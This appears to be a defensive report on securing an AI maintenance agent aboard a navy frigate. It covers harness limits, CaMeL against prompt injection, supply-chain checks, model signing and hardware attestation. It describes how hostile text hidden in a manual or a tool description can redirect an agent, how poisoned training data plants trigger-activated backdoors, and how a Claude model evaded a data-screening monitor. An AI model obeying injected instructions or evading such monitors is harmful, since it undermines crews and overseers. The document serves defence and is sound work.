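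The developers fixed the flaw in Langflow 1.3.0. AhnLab's *Langflow Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-3248)* links to the code change, titled "fix: auth current user on code validation". That title describes only a check on who is sending the code, so an intruder with a stolen login could presumably still run commands. This is a good reason to isolate such a server even after patching it.

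A threat model that listed every address reachable without a login would probably have revealed the problem before the attack on Langflow. Resistance to prompt injection would not have helped, because the attack did not involve a language model. A memory-safe language would not have helped either, because Langflow is already written in one.

### How common are such flaws?

One case doesn't show how common such flaws are in agents. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for places where frameworks run text from a model as code. They found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, and 19 of them allowed remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs on the machine. They also tested 51 public applications and found 17 vulnerable. Unlike in the Langflow attack, the attacker asked the model for malicious code, and the framework ran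 the answer. The programming error is much the same in both cases, because the software ran text that an outsider could control.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan et al., 2025) reports a scan of 1,899 open-source tool servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common protocol. The scan found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers and tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model, in 5.5%.

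Those percentages come from automated scanners, which miss some flaws and report others that do not exist. Many public tool servers are also small volunteer projects, so the rate for a navy contractor's software could be quite different. The studies support the claim that ordinary errors are common in agent software, but neither counted real attacks, so they do not show how many compromises begin with such errors.

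### Why the limits belong in the harness

Suppose the prompt for the frigate's model includes an instruction never to order more than ten bearings. The instruction makes a larger order less likely, but a line of code in the harness that rejects any quantity above ten makes it impossible through that tool, provided the code is correct and nobody can bypass it. The model's response to the instruction depends on the rest of its input, some of which an attacker may have written, whereas the harness runs the same check whatever the manual contains.

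Least privilege is the simplest limit of this kind. The agent gets only the access its job requires, such as a database account that can read stock records but not change them. Per-call authorization adds a check before every action. The harness checks who started the job, which tool the model has requested and with what values. If the officer approves an order for one bearing, the approval should cover exactly that order. The harness can store a fingerprint of the approved text, so that a later change to the quantity cancels the approval.

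The system in *Progent* (Shi et al., 2025) checks each tool call against a policy written in a small language designed for the purpose. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 41.2% to 2.2%. The protection depends on the policy, so an attacker can still use email if the policy allows messages to any address.

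Sandboxing limits the damage if other safeguards fail. The agent's tools run in an isolated environment with few files and, by default, no network connection. A container is a lighter form of isolation than a virtual machine, but it shares the host's operating system kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is usually harder to escape from, so an agent that writes and runs programs needs one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that an attacker who compromises one agent's environment can move to others if they are poorly separated.

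All of these measures can miss an attack that combines permitted actions. If the frigate's agent also had a tool for sending parts requests to a supplier, the hidden line in the repair manual could lead it to read the list of defects and then message the supplier, both of which are permitted. A check that examines one call at a time, without tracking where the text came from, might let the message through.

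### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, built a system called CaMeL to close this gap. It uses two models and a program that supervises them. The first model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short computer program. The second model reads untrusted material, such as manuals, emails and web pages, but it has no tools and can only fill in values that the plan needs.

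A special interpreter then runs the plan. It labels every value with its source and who may receive it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a security policy written in ordinary code.

A sailor asks the agent to find the right bearing in the manual and request one from the supplier. The first model writes a three-step plan: get the part number from the manual, look it up in the database, and send the request. The second model then reads the manual, including the hidden line about the defect list. It may well be fooled, but it can only return a value for the part number, so the hidden line cannot add a step to the plan. Even if the first model had included the defect list in its plan by mistake, the interpreter would block the message, because the list's label does not include the supplier among its permitted readers.

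CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it. The protection therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by about a twelfth. An earlier version of the paper reported 67%, so some of the original reduction came from the implementation rather than the idea. That version also reported that a typical task needed nearly three times as much text processing, which matters on a ship with one server.

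The guarantee does not stop a falsified manual from supplying the wrong part number, in which case the plan will order the wrong part. The harness's database check would catch a number that does not exist, but not a real number for a different bearing. Somebody also has to write the policies, and if the policies are too strict, the system will ask the crew for permission so often that people start approving requests without reading them.

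Some jobs also do not fit a plan made in advance. If a sailor tells the agent to follow whatever troubleshooting steps the manual gives, the agent's actions depend on the manual's text, which CaMeL forbids. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on agents that operate a computer through its screen, where each step normally depends on what the last one displayed. They had the planner write out all the possible branches before it saw anything untrusted. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also sometimes alter the screen so that the agent took the wrong branch of the plan, and preventing this required further defences.

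The trade-off looks good for the frigate's agent, which has few tools and does repetitive jobs. When an order is blocked, the crew has to spend some time at a keyboard. An agent that investigates unfamiliar faults would lose much more from the same trade-off.

### What mathematical proof can and cannot cover

CaMeL's protection relies on an interpreter that could contain bugs. Testing can find bugs, but it cannot show that none remain. Formal verification tries to rule them out. Engineers state mathematically what a program must do, then use proof software to show that the code does it for every possible input. NIST's draft framework recommends such methods where appropriate, particularly for high-risk code.

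The best-known military example is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started in 2012. Its teams rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The helicopter used seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers had proved that its code matches its specification. The kernel kept the mission software, including the camera software, apart from the flight controls.

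DARPA then let professional attackers start from inside the camera's part of the system. They could crash that part but could not break out of it or disturb the flight. This is stronger evidence than a proof alone, because the attackers could look for mistakes in the proof's assumptions. However, the test covered only particular aircraft and one group of attackers.

The original seL4 proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and took around 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools. Proof software has improved a great deal since then, so that figure is a poor guide to the effort a proof would take today. DARPA has since tried to make the methods practical for ordinary engineers through a newer programme, PROVERS. Another DARPA programme, TRACTOR, aims to translate old C code into Rust automatically, which would bring memory safety to programs that are too expensive to rewrite by hand.

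Some properties of a harness suit this kind of proof. For example, engineers could try to prove that no work order for listed equipment reaches the tool without the officer's approval, or that the harness never calls a tool outside its list. The proof would treat the model as a source of arbitrary text, so it would hold whatever the model produced. It would still hold only if the hardware works, the equipment list is right and the officer's key has not been stolen.

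No comparable proof exists for the model's judgement, partly because language models are so large. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) verified properties of neural networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, but each network had 300 artificial neurons and took five numbers as input. A language model is many millions of times larger. The deeper problem is that a proof needs a mathematical specification of correct behaviour. Engineers can specify that an aircraft must turn if another is closer than a certain distance, but nobody has a mathematical definition of a sensible repair plan, or of text that counts as an instruction rather than as content.

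DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, announced in 2017, addressed the same problem in vehicles with learned components by combining verification at the design stage with monitoring during operation. A simpler program monitors the learned component and takes over if that component leaves a safe range. The harness does this job for an agent, but "safe" is much harder to define for a maintenance plan than for a vehicle's speed.

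### The Pentagon's rules for mission software

DoW Instruction 8430.01, on accelerated mission software, took effect on 8 September 2026. It applies to every part of the department and covers software from development to retirement, including firmware and cloud services. Research projects and prototypes are exempt until they move into acquisition or operational use. If the frigate's agent began as a prototype, its developers may later have to reconstruct evidence that they weren't required to collect during prototyping.

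All software on the department's networks must have machine-readable evidence of its components, how its developers built it, and its security. The department's chief information officer decides the formats. The security requirements include least privilege, input validation, prevention of injection attacks, fault tolerance and a way to roll back. Automated tests supply part of the evidence, but teams must also arrange periodic independent government tests. The evidence goes to the officials who assess and authorize systems, so they should be able to spot poor engineering before deployment.

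The instruction also covers the use of AI to help write software. It treats AI-generated code as "unverified input", much as a careful harness treats a model's requests. Developers remain fully accountable for such code, which Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took to mean that staff could be held responsible if things go badly. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions. In the frigate's harness, those would include the code that checks for the officer's approval.

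AI-generated code that is not critical must go through the same or similar review and testing as handwritten code. Before it joins a codebase, a person or tool must check it for issues such as vulnerabilities, logical errors and licence problems. The text is unclear on whether the reviewer must be human. Teams under pressure will probably use automated review, perhaps by another model.

Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. Code.mil explains the difficulty behind this rule. When an agent writes or substantially changes code, the code's origin differs from that of human-written code, which complicates the usual list of components. The coding tools also need formal approval, and their makers must have followed the cybersecurity requirements in DoD's Tailoring Guide. The guide is otherwise advisory, so the instruction applies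 it more strictly to coding tools than to the frigate's agent.

### How secure is AI-written code?

Veracode's *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* tested more than 100 models on 80 programming tasks, each of which could be completed securely or insecurely. The models introduced a known type of vulnerability in 45% of cases. Veracode sells code-testing software, so it profits from concern about insecure code, and its tasks were short exercises chosen because they invite particular mistakes.

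*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao et al., 2025) used a more realistic test, giving coding agents 200 feature requests from real open-source projects. With Claude 4 Sonnet, one agent produced working code for 61% of the requests, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure. These results look worse than they would for everyday work because human programmers had introduced vulnerabilities when they originally wrote these features. The study shows that agents repeat mistakes people make, but it doesn't show that agents make more of them.

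Both studies tested models from 2025, and coding models have improved a lot since then, so the studies' percentages should not be applied to the tools a contractor uses now. The more lasting finding is the gap between code that works and code that is secure. A user notices quickly if a work-order form fails to open, but may never notice that it accepts orders from anyone on the network.

Figures from the armed forces are less systematic. GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* reports that Leroy Mrozowski, a software lead at a Navy weapons laboratory, said teams reject about 70% of AI-generated code before production. His estimate suggests that reviewers there are reading the code, but it is not a rate of security flaws because it includes code rejected for any reason, such as style or irrelevance.

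Kurt Jarvis, an Air Force software official, would prefer that AI write less code and instead help developers find and reuse trusted code that the service already maintains, according to GovCIO Media's *Air Force Software Official*. Reuse would leave less new code to review, but old code has flaws too, and a model can introduce new ones when it connects sound components.

The Pentagon's rules are harder to apply when an agent writes code while it is working. Suppose the frigate's agent could write a short script to sort vibration readings, run it once and delete it. The instruction requires review and testing for all AI-generated scripts, but it describes the detailed review as happening before code joins a codebase, and this script would never join one. Nobody could review such scripts by hand as fast as an agent produces them. The Navy could run them in a sandbox with no network and no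 access to the work-order tool, or it could give the agent only two fixed tools that accept nothing but forms, as the frigate's designers did.

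## How can outside models, data and tools be trusted?

The contractor that builds the frigate's agent writes only a small part of the software on the ship's server. One company trained the model, another wrote the program that runs it, and hundreds of libraries come from firms and volunteers that the Navy has never dealt with. DoD counts poisoned datasets, compromised hardware and compromised commercial products among the threats in acquiring AI, and it expects suppliers to meet the same security standards as the organisation that will use the system.

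### From training data to the ship

Suppose a company trains a language model, largely on public web pages, and publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. The contractor fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller dataset of old Navy repair records. It then packs the harness and the program that runs the model, along with their libraries, into a container image, a single package that starts the same way on any suitable server. The agent's two tools run as separate tool servers.

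| Step | What someone could tamper with | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages for the first training | Documents planted to create a backdoor | Records of where the text came from, and filtering |
| Repair records for fine-tuning | Planted examples or false repairs | A log of who added what, and a sealed copy of the approved data |
| Weights | The file, swapped or altered on its way to the contractor | The developer's digital signature |
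| Libraries | A malicious release, or a package with a look-alike name | A list of exact versions |
| Container image | Code inserted while a machine assembles the image | A signed record of the build |
| Tool servers | A tool or its description, changed after approval | A registry of approved versions |

A backdoor is hidden behaviour activated by a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase in the input. If someone adds malicious code to a library, a reviewer can compare the new version with the old one and read what changed, but comparing two sets of model weights shows only that they differ, not how the difference affects the model's behaviour.

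### What a bill of materials records

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, including those nested inside other components. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published with 17 American and foreign partners, sets out what each list should contain. An entry gives a component's name, version, producer, licence and identifiers, the components it depends on, and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The list also records who made it, when, with what tool, and whether they worked from the source code or the finished program. There are 17 fields in all, up from seven in the 2021 version, according to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*.

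The Log4j flaw of 2021 showed why such lists are useful. Log4j was often buried several layers deep in commercial products, so many organisations spent weeks finding out where they had it. An organisation with a store of SBOMs can search for an affected component with a database query.

Suppose researchers announce a flaw in the library that reads PDF manuals on the frigate. The Navy's security team searches its SBOMs for the library's identifier and the affected versions. It finds the library in the agent's container image on twelve ships and in a records system ashore. The team then checks whether each system uses the faulty function, because a program can include a library without calling every function in it. The ships' systems do use it, so their crews stop loading new manuals until a patch arrives. The records system never opens PDFs from outside, so its patch can wait.

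CISA also wants recipients to be able to conclude that a component's flaw does not affect them if the SBOM does not list that component. This conclusion is safe only if the SBOM is complete. SBOM authors must state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld, but they can do this only for gaps they know about.

AI-written code makes such gaps more likely. Trent (2026), in *SBOMs Under Pressure*, warned that coding assistants routinely add code and dependencies that never appear in a traditional SBOM. CISA advises listing code copied from another project as a local copy of that project, so that a later search will find it. But a coding model may reproduce a flawed function without any record of its origin, and the developer then doesn't know which project to list.

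The American guidance is not legally binding, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in the technical documentation of products with digital elements. Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027. It exempts products made exclusively for defence, although warships also carry a lot of software that is sold to civilians.

### What a bill of materials for AI adds

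An ordinary SBOM might describe the frigate's model as one large file with a name and a version. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of further elements for SBOMs to include. For each model, the list includes a hash of the weights, the training methods, known limitations and the earlier models it derives from. For each dataset, it includes the source, the collection and labelling methods, the sensitivity of the data and a hash of the file.

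Lineage is probably the most useful addition for a security team. If researchers find a backdoor in a published model, the Navy needs to find every system built on it, and those systems may have different names. A search of the lineage entries would find the frigate's maintenance model and, for example, a supply clerk's AI assistant ashore that a different contractor had fine-tuned from the same weights.

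The dataset entries are likely to be weaker in practice. Many developers keep their training data secret, and a link to the developer's own documentation is enough for several elements. The working group also considered a separate element for how much autonomy a system has, which it thought might become more relevant as agents develop, but left it out. An AI bill of materials could therefore meet the minimum without showing whether the frigate's agent drafts work orders or issues them.

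The G7 agencies add that a bill of materials is of little use by itself and has to be fed into tools that search for vulnerabilities. Those tools rely on catalogues built mainly for software flaws. News of a poisoned dataset may instead reach the Navy through a research paper or an email from the supplier, and somebody would then have to set up the search by hand.

### Checking a signature on a model

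An SBOM may contain the correct hash of a model, but an attacker who can replace the model on a download page can often replace the hash beside it. A digital signature protects against this. The model's developer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. The check has four steps.

1. **Hash.** The developer runs every file in the model through a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. The developer lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
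2. **Sign.** A signing program combines the manifest *m* with the private key to produce a signature, *s* = Sign(private key, *m*).
3. **Publish.** The developer posts the weights, the manifest and the signature. It supplies the public key by another route, such as the contract, so that an intruder on the download site cannot replace that too.
4. **Verify.** The contractor recomputes the hash of each file it received and compares the results with the manifest. It then runs Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if somebody used the matching private key to sign exactly this manifest.

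If either comparison fails, the contractor discards the files. If both succeed, it fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the developer's signature no longer applies, and the contractor has to sign the new model and record the original's hash as an input. The ship's server can repeat the verification with the contractor's public key every time it loads the model. That check establishes which file is on the disk, but proving what the server is running at a given moment requires hardware support.

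Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything. An attacker can also send the ship an older model that has a valid signature and a weakness they know how to exploit, so the server has to check the version as well as the signature.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for model signatures in 2025. The format puts the manifest and signature in one small file that is distributed with the model, and it works with weights stored in any file format. Developers can sign with ordinary keys, with certificates from their organisation, or through Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an identity such as an email address and records it in a public log. A company can check the log for signatures made in its name without its authorization. NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue the same year.

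*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer et al., 2024) compared how often packages were signed. Almost all packages on Maven Central, a registry for Java software, had signatures because the registry requires them. Very few did on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Registry rules affected the signing rate more than news of attacks did. The study predates the OpenSSF format, but Hugging Face still lets people upload unsigned models, so better tools alone may not raise the rate much.

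### Build provenance

In 2020, investigators found that intruders had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, a company that sold network-management software to much of the US government. A build system turns source code into a finished program. The intruders' software swapped in a malicious file during the build, and SolarWinds signed the resulting update as usual. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. Neither checking the signature nor reviewing the stored source code would have revealed the change.

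Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework that Google started and OpenSSF now maintains, addresses this weakness. It calls for provenance, a record of the build service that made a program, the source code version and settings it used, and the hash of the result. At level 1 the record only has to exist, so it helps mainly against mistakes. At level 2 a hosted build service creates and signs it. At level 3 the service also isolates each build from the others and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps, so a malicious build script cannot forge the record.

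Before the frigate's container image leaves the contractor, the Navy's tools can use the provenance to check the image's hash, the identity of the build service, and whether reviewers approved that version of the source code. If an engineer had built the image on a personal laptop, the check would fail even if the code was harmless.

SLSA level 3 would have made the SolarWinds attack harder, but an intruder who fully controls the build service can still produce false provenance. One way to detect this is to have two independent services build the same source and compare the hashes of the results. This works for the harness if its engineers make the build repeatable. It is impractical for a large model, since training can take months on thousands of chips, and small differences in the order of calculations usually change the weights. Provenance for a model is therefore closer to a signed statement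 by its developer that others can't check by rebuilding the model. SLSA levels also cover only the program being built, so a level 3 image can contain a library with no provenance.

### Model files that run code

A model file can contain malicious code, even though the weights themselves are only numbers. For years, Python developers usually saved models in a format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can include importing a function and calling it. An attacker can therefore hide a command in the file that runs as soon as somebody loads the model.

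Safetensors, a newer format from Hugging Face, stores a short description of the weights followed by their values, with no instructions to run. A model in this format can still come with Python scripts in the same folder, and some loading tools will run them if the user allows it. PyTorch, the most common software for training models, now also reads pickle files in a restricted mode by default. A flaw in this mode, CVE-2025-32434, let a malicious file run code in versions before 2.6.

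In *PickleBall* (2025), Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. Estimates of how many files are dangerous depend heavily on what counts as dangerous. Protect AI, a security company that scans files for Hugging Face, reported in April 2025 that it had examined 4.47 million model versions and found unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. In *Models Are Codes* (2024), Zhao and colleagues searched specifically for malicious files and found 91 among more than 705,000 models.

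The much larger figure includes files that merely use risky functions, and it comes from a company that sells scanning. The smaller one omits whatever the researchers' method missed. Even so, the evidence suggests that malware is rare on the site but unsafe habits are common. The Navy will choose a well-known model rather than a random upload, so its risk is probably lower than either figure implies.

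Scanners miss some attacks. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face whose pickle files were broken partway through. The harmful instructions came before the break, so they ran when somebody loaded the file. The site's scanner failed on the damaged files and did not flag them. The frigate's contractor can avoid this problem by accepting only safetensors files. If a model is available only as a pickle, the contractor can convert it on an isolated machine and sign the result.

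### A registry for tools

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn of "squatting", in which attackers publish a malicious tool under a legitimate or similar name. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported such a case involving postmark-mcp, an unofficial package that let agents send messages through Postmark, a commercial email service. Fifteen versions worked as advertised, but the next had an extra line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the package's author. Users whose systems installed updates automatically got that version without doing anything.

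The agencies recommend a trusted registry of outside components, with a list of approved tools and versions that staff check regularly. For the frigate, a registry entry could hold the tool's source, its exact version, the hash of its code, the hash of the description that the model reads, and the name of the reviewer. When the harness starts, it compares the installed tools with the registry and blocks any that differ. An organisation that had pinned postmark-mcp to its fifteenth version would have kept that version until somebody reviewed the sixteenth, which contained one suspicious line.

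Pinning depends on having a copy of the tool. If a tool runs on a supplier's server, the supplier can change what the tool does without changing its address or version number, and the harness can detect only a change in the description. This is partly why both of the frigate's tools run on board. Pinning also keeps old flaws in place, so the registry's owner needs a quick way to approve security updates.

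DoD wants models kept in a similar secure catalogue, where teams can find them and reuse them on other missions or fine-tune them for new tasks. One careful review then benefits many systems, but a backdoor that the review misses reaches all of them in a model with a valid catalogue entry.

### Poisoned training data

A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. If an outsider created a backdoor in a model by planting documents in the web pages used to train it, the developer will sign the model unaware of the backdoor.

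Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data to poison a model. Larger models train on more text, so this assumption implied that poisoning would become impractical as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

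Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on amounts of text that mostly grew in proportion to the model's size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a working backdoor.

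The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and its scores on standard tests barely changed, so it would have passed an acceptance test that did not include the trigger.

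This makes poisoning a more practical threat, because a single person could plausibly publish 250 web pages. But gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. The researchers did not test a backdoor that makes an agent take harmful actions, which might need more examples. They also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial developers do later. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor. Their largest model was also small by current standards.

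Even the gibberish backdoor would matter for the frigate, because an adversary could put the trigger in a supplier's manual and disable the agent when they chose, and the crew would have to plan repairs by hand. The fine-tuning data may be a bigger worry, because it is much smaller and one dishonest clerk could add a few hundred false repair records.

### Can screening find the poison?

Inspecting the training data is the obvious defence, but it can miss data that makes a model misaligned, meaning that the model behaves in ways its developers do not want. In late 2026, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a case in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They had a Claude model write training examples intended to leave a small test model misaligned while passing a monitor similar to those the company uses on its own training data. Given enough attempts,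 Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

The contest deliberately favoured the attacker, which could practise against the monitor without limit. A person who plants web pages usually gets no feedback from the monitor. The monitor is also only one of Anthropic's defences, and developers can use the successful examples to improve it. The result is still a reason not to treat a clean scan as proof that a dataset is safe.

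Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that fine-tuning small models on poisoned data alone had little or no effect, but adding clean data of the same kind produced a backdoor. In one experiment, the poisoned data were lists of numbers that a model wrote for a user named Michael while under instructions to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on them alone kept answering in English. When the researchers mixed in ordinary lists written for other users, the model began to answer in German, but only when a prompt mentioned Michael.

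Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. If every list comes from Michael, the effect of his name can't be separated from the effect of the task. Once the data includes other users with normal answers, the name explains the difference. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which clean data did not weaken the attack. Souly's team always included harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, in its fine-tuning experiments, so its models already had a contrast to learn from.

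An auditor might test a batch of repair records by training a small model on that batch alone and looking for odd behaviour. Clarke's result means the batch could pass this test and still create a backdoor once the contractor combines it with records from other ships. The contractor should therefore test a model trained on the full mixture, with prompts that vary names, ships and suppliers, since any of them could be the trigger.

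### What scanning and provenance can still do

Scanning still catches ordinary malware in model files and crude poisoning in datasets with little effort. Signatures and pinned versions stop an outsider from swapping the model after its developer releases it, so an attacker must influence its training instead, which is harder. Restricting access to the repair records reduces the number of people who could influence the training that way, and a log of additions lets investigators trace a suspicious record to an account.

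Provenance is most valuable after someone has reported a problem. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, so the defender can inspect both the data and the model afterwards. If a phrase in a manual makes one ship's agent produce nonsense, investigators can search the training data for that phrase. They can use the dataset's hash to confirm that they have the same records the contractor used, and lineage entries to identify other models to withdraw before anyone tries to remove the backdoor.

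If the supplier deletes its fine-tuning data after training, investigators will have only the model's weights to examine. The Navy can contractually require the supplier to keep a sealed copy of the data for as long as any ship runs the model.

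## What can a trusted hardware platform prove?

When the frigate's server checks the signature on its model, the result is only as reliable as the software that runs the check. An intruder who controls the operating system can alter that software so that it approves every file. Engineers therefore start the checks in hardware, before the operating system loads, and have a different machine examine the results.

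### The root of trust

A typical server has two roots of trust. One is a short program that the manufacturer fixes permanently in a chip. It runs first when the power comes on. Nobody can rewrite this program, so malware cannot replace it, but the manufacturer cannot correct a mistake in it either.

The other is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor that signs data with private keys and never releases them. It also keeps a record of what the server has loaded. The Defense Department's 2014 cybersecurity instruction calls for a TPM in new computers where the technology is available.

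The Navy has to assume that both parts work properly. Manufacturers put a certificate in each TPM, so a buyer can confirm that the chip is genuine, but a genuine chip can still have a design flaw.

### Secure boot

A server starts in stages. The fixed program loads the firmware, the firmware loads a boot loader, and the boot loader loads the operating system, which starts the harness and the program that runs the model. With secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next one and runs it only if the signature is valid. If somebody puts an unsigned boot loader on the frigate's disk, the server does not start.

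Secure boot can accept old code with known flaws. In 2023 the security company ESET analysed BlackLotus, malware that loaded before Windows on fully updated computers with secure boot on. It included its own copy of an older Microsoft boot program, which had a valid signature but contained a flaw that Microsoft had fixed more than a year earlier. Microsoft had not yet revoked the old program, and revoking it would have stopped many legitimate recovery disks from working.

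Manufacturers also mishandle keys. In 2024 the firmware security company Binarly found that hundreds of computer models relied on test keys, some labelled "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of one key had leaked, so anyone who found it could sign boot software that the affected computers would accept.

### Measured boot

Measured boot records what loads, but does not block anything. Each stage computes a hash of the next one, sends that measurement to the TPM, and only then runs the code. The TPM combines each measurement with the value already in one of its registers:

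*new value* = H(*old value* ‖ *new measurement*)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software can only add another measurement to the register and cannot set the register to a value of its choice. The register returns to zero only when the server restarts.

As a simplified example, let the hash H(*x*) be the remainder when *x*² is divided by 97. The boot loader's measurement is 25 and the operating system's is 58.

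1. The register starts at 00. Joining 00 and 25 gives 0025, and H(0025) = 43.
2. The register now holds 43. Joining 43 and 58 gives 4358, and H(4358) = 49.

If an attacker alters the boot loader so that its measurement becomes 26, the register goes to 94 and then 73. If the same two measurements arrive in the opposite order, the register ends at 65. The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order.

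The altered boot loader cannot remove its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before the boot loader ran. It could only search for an extra measurement that would return the register to 49. This takes at most 100 guesses with the toy hash, but would take about 2²⁵⁶ with SHA-256, far more than any computer could make.

The server also keeps an ordinary log of the individual measurements. A checker can repeat the calculation from the log and compare the result with the register. If the two match, nobody has edited the log, and the checker can use it to see which component has changed.

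### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, another machine checks these records before it trusts the server. Suppose a small key server in a separate locked compartment on the frigate holds the credentials for the parts database. It has to be on board because the satellite link may be down. When the agent's server starts, the two machines go through four steps.

1. **Challenge.** The key server sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
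2. **Report.** The agent's server creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. Its TPM then signs the nonce, the register values and the new public key together.
3. **Comparison.** The key server checks the signature against the TPM key that the Navy registered when it installed the server. It checks the nonce, then compares each measurement with a list of approved values.
4. **Release.** If everything matches, the key server encrypts a short-lived database credential with the new public key and sends it.

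Without the nonce, an intruder could save a good report on Monday, tamper with the server on Tuesday and then resend Monday's report. The new public key prevents what the computer scientist Bryan Parno named the "cuckoo attack" in 2008. In this attack, a compromised server passes the challenge to a clean one and forwards the clean server's report as its own. Because the report contains the clean server's public key, only that server can decrypt the credential that comes back.

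### Releasing credentials to the frigate's agent

Measured boot often stops at the operating system, so the Navy would have to extend it to the agent. The operating system can measure the container image that holds the harness. A start-up program can measure the weights, and should also measure the prompts and tool definitions. For example, hashing a 100-gigabyte model at two gigabytes a second would add about 50 seconds to each restart.

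The agent then receives its database credential only if the host, harness and weights all match the approved versions. An intruder who swaps in an older model with a valid signature does not get the credential, because that model is no longer on the approved list. Copying the server's disk does not reveal a password, because none is stored there.

This is a good defence against the stolen and shared agent keys that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn about. They also warn against checking permissions only at start-up, and attestation should likewise be repeated after start-up. If the credential expires every hour, the server has to produce a new report every hour, and the key server can refuse a version that the Navy has withdrawn since the last report.

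A strict key server can also cause an outage. If an approved value is missing from its list, the agent loses access to the database mid-voyage, even without an attack. The engineering officer could keep a sealed emergency password for this. An intruder could use it too, so the database should record each use and the crew should replace the password afterwards.

### Trusted execution environments

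A key server can use TPM attestation to check which operating system another server is running, but that operating system can still read everything in that server's memory. An attacker who later takes over the operating system can copy the weights, the defect list and the database credential. A trusted execution environment uses hardware to isolate code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from administrators.

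Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Protecting the whole machine suits a language model better because engineers do not have to divide up the software. The processor encrypts the protected memory and blocks other programs from reading it. It can also produce a signed report of what it loaded. *TEE.fail*, Georgia Tech's project page for an attack on these systems, describes the systems' goal as protecting data and computation even when an attacker fully controls the host.

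Large models usually run on AI accelerators, so the protection has to extend to those chips. NVIDIA added it to its H100 accelerator. The main processor and the H100 check each other's identity, then encrypt the data that passes between them. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory. NVIDIA instead relies on access controls and on the memory's location inside the same sealed package as the H100's processor, where it is difficult to reach.

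On the frigate, this would protect the agent from a compromised operating system or from another contractor's program on the same server. It would not guarantee availability, because whoever controls the host can still switch the agent off. It also does not filter the agent's inputs, so it does not prevent prompt injection.

### The cost in speed

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and colleagues, 2025) measured how much hardware protection slows Meta's Llama 2 models. On Intel processors, it reduced throughput (the amount of text processed per second) by less than 10% and increased delays by less than 20%. On an NVIDIA H100, it reduced throughput by 4–8%, and the loss shrank as inputs grew longer and the chip handled more requests at once.

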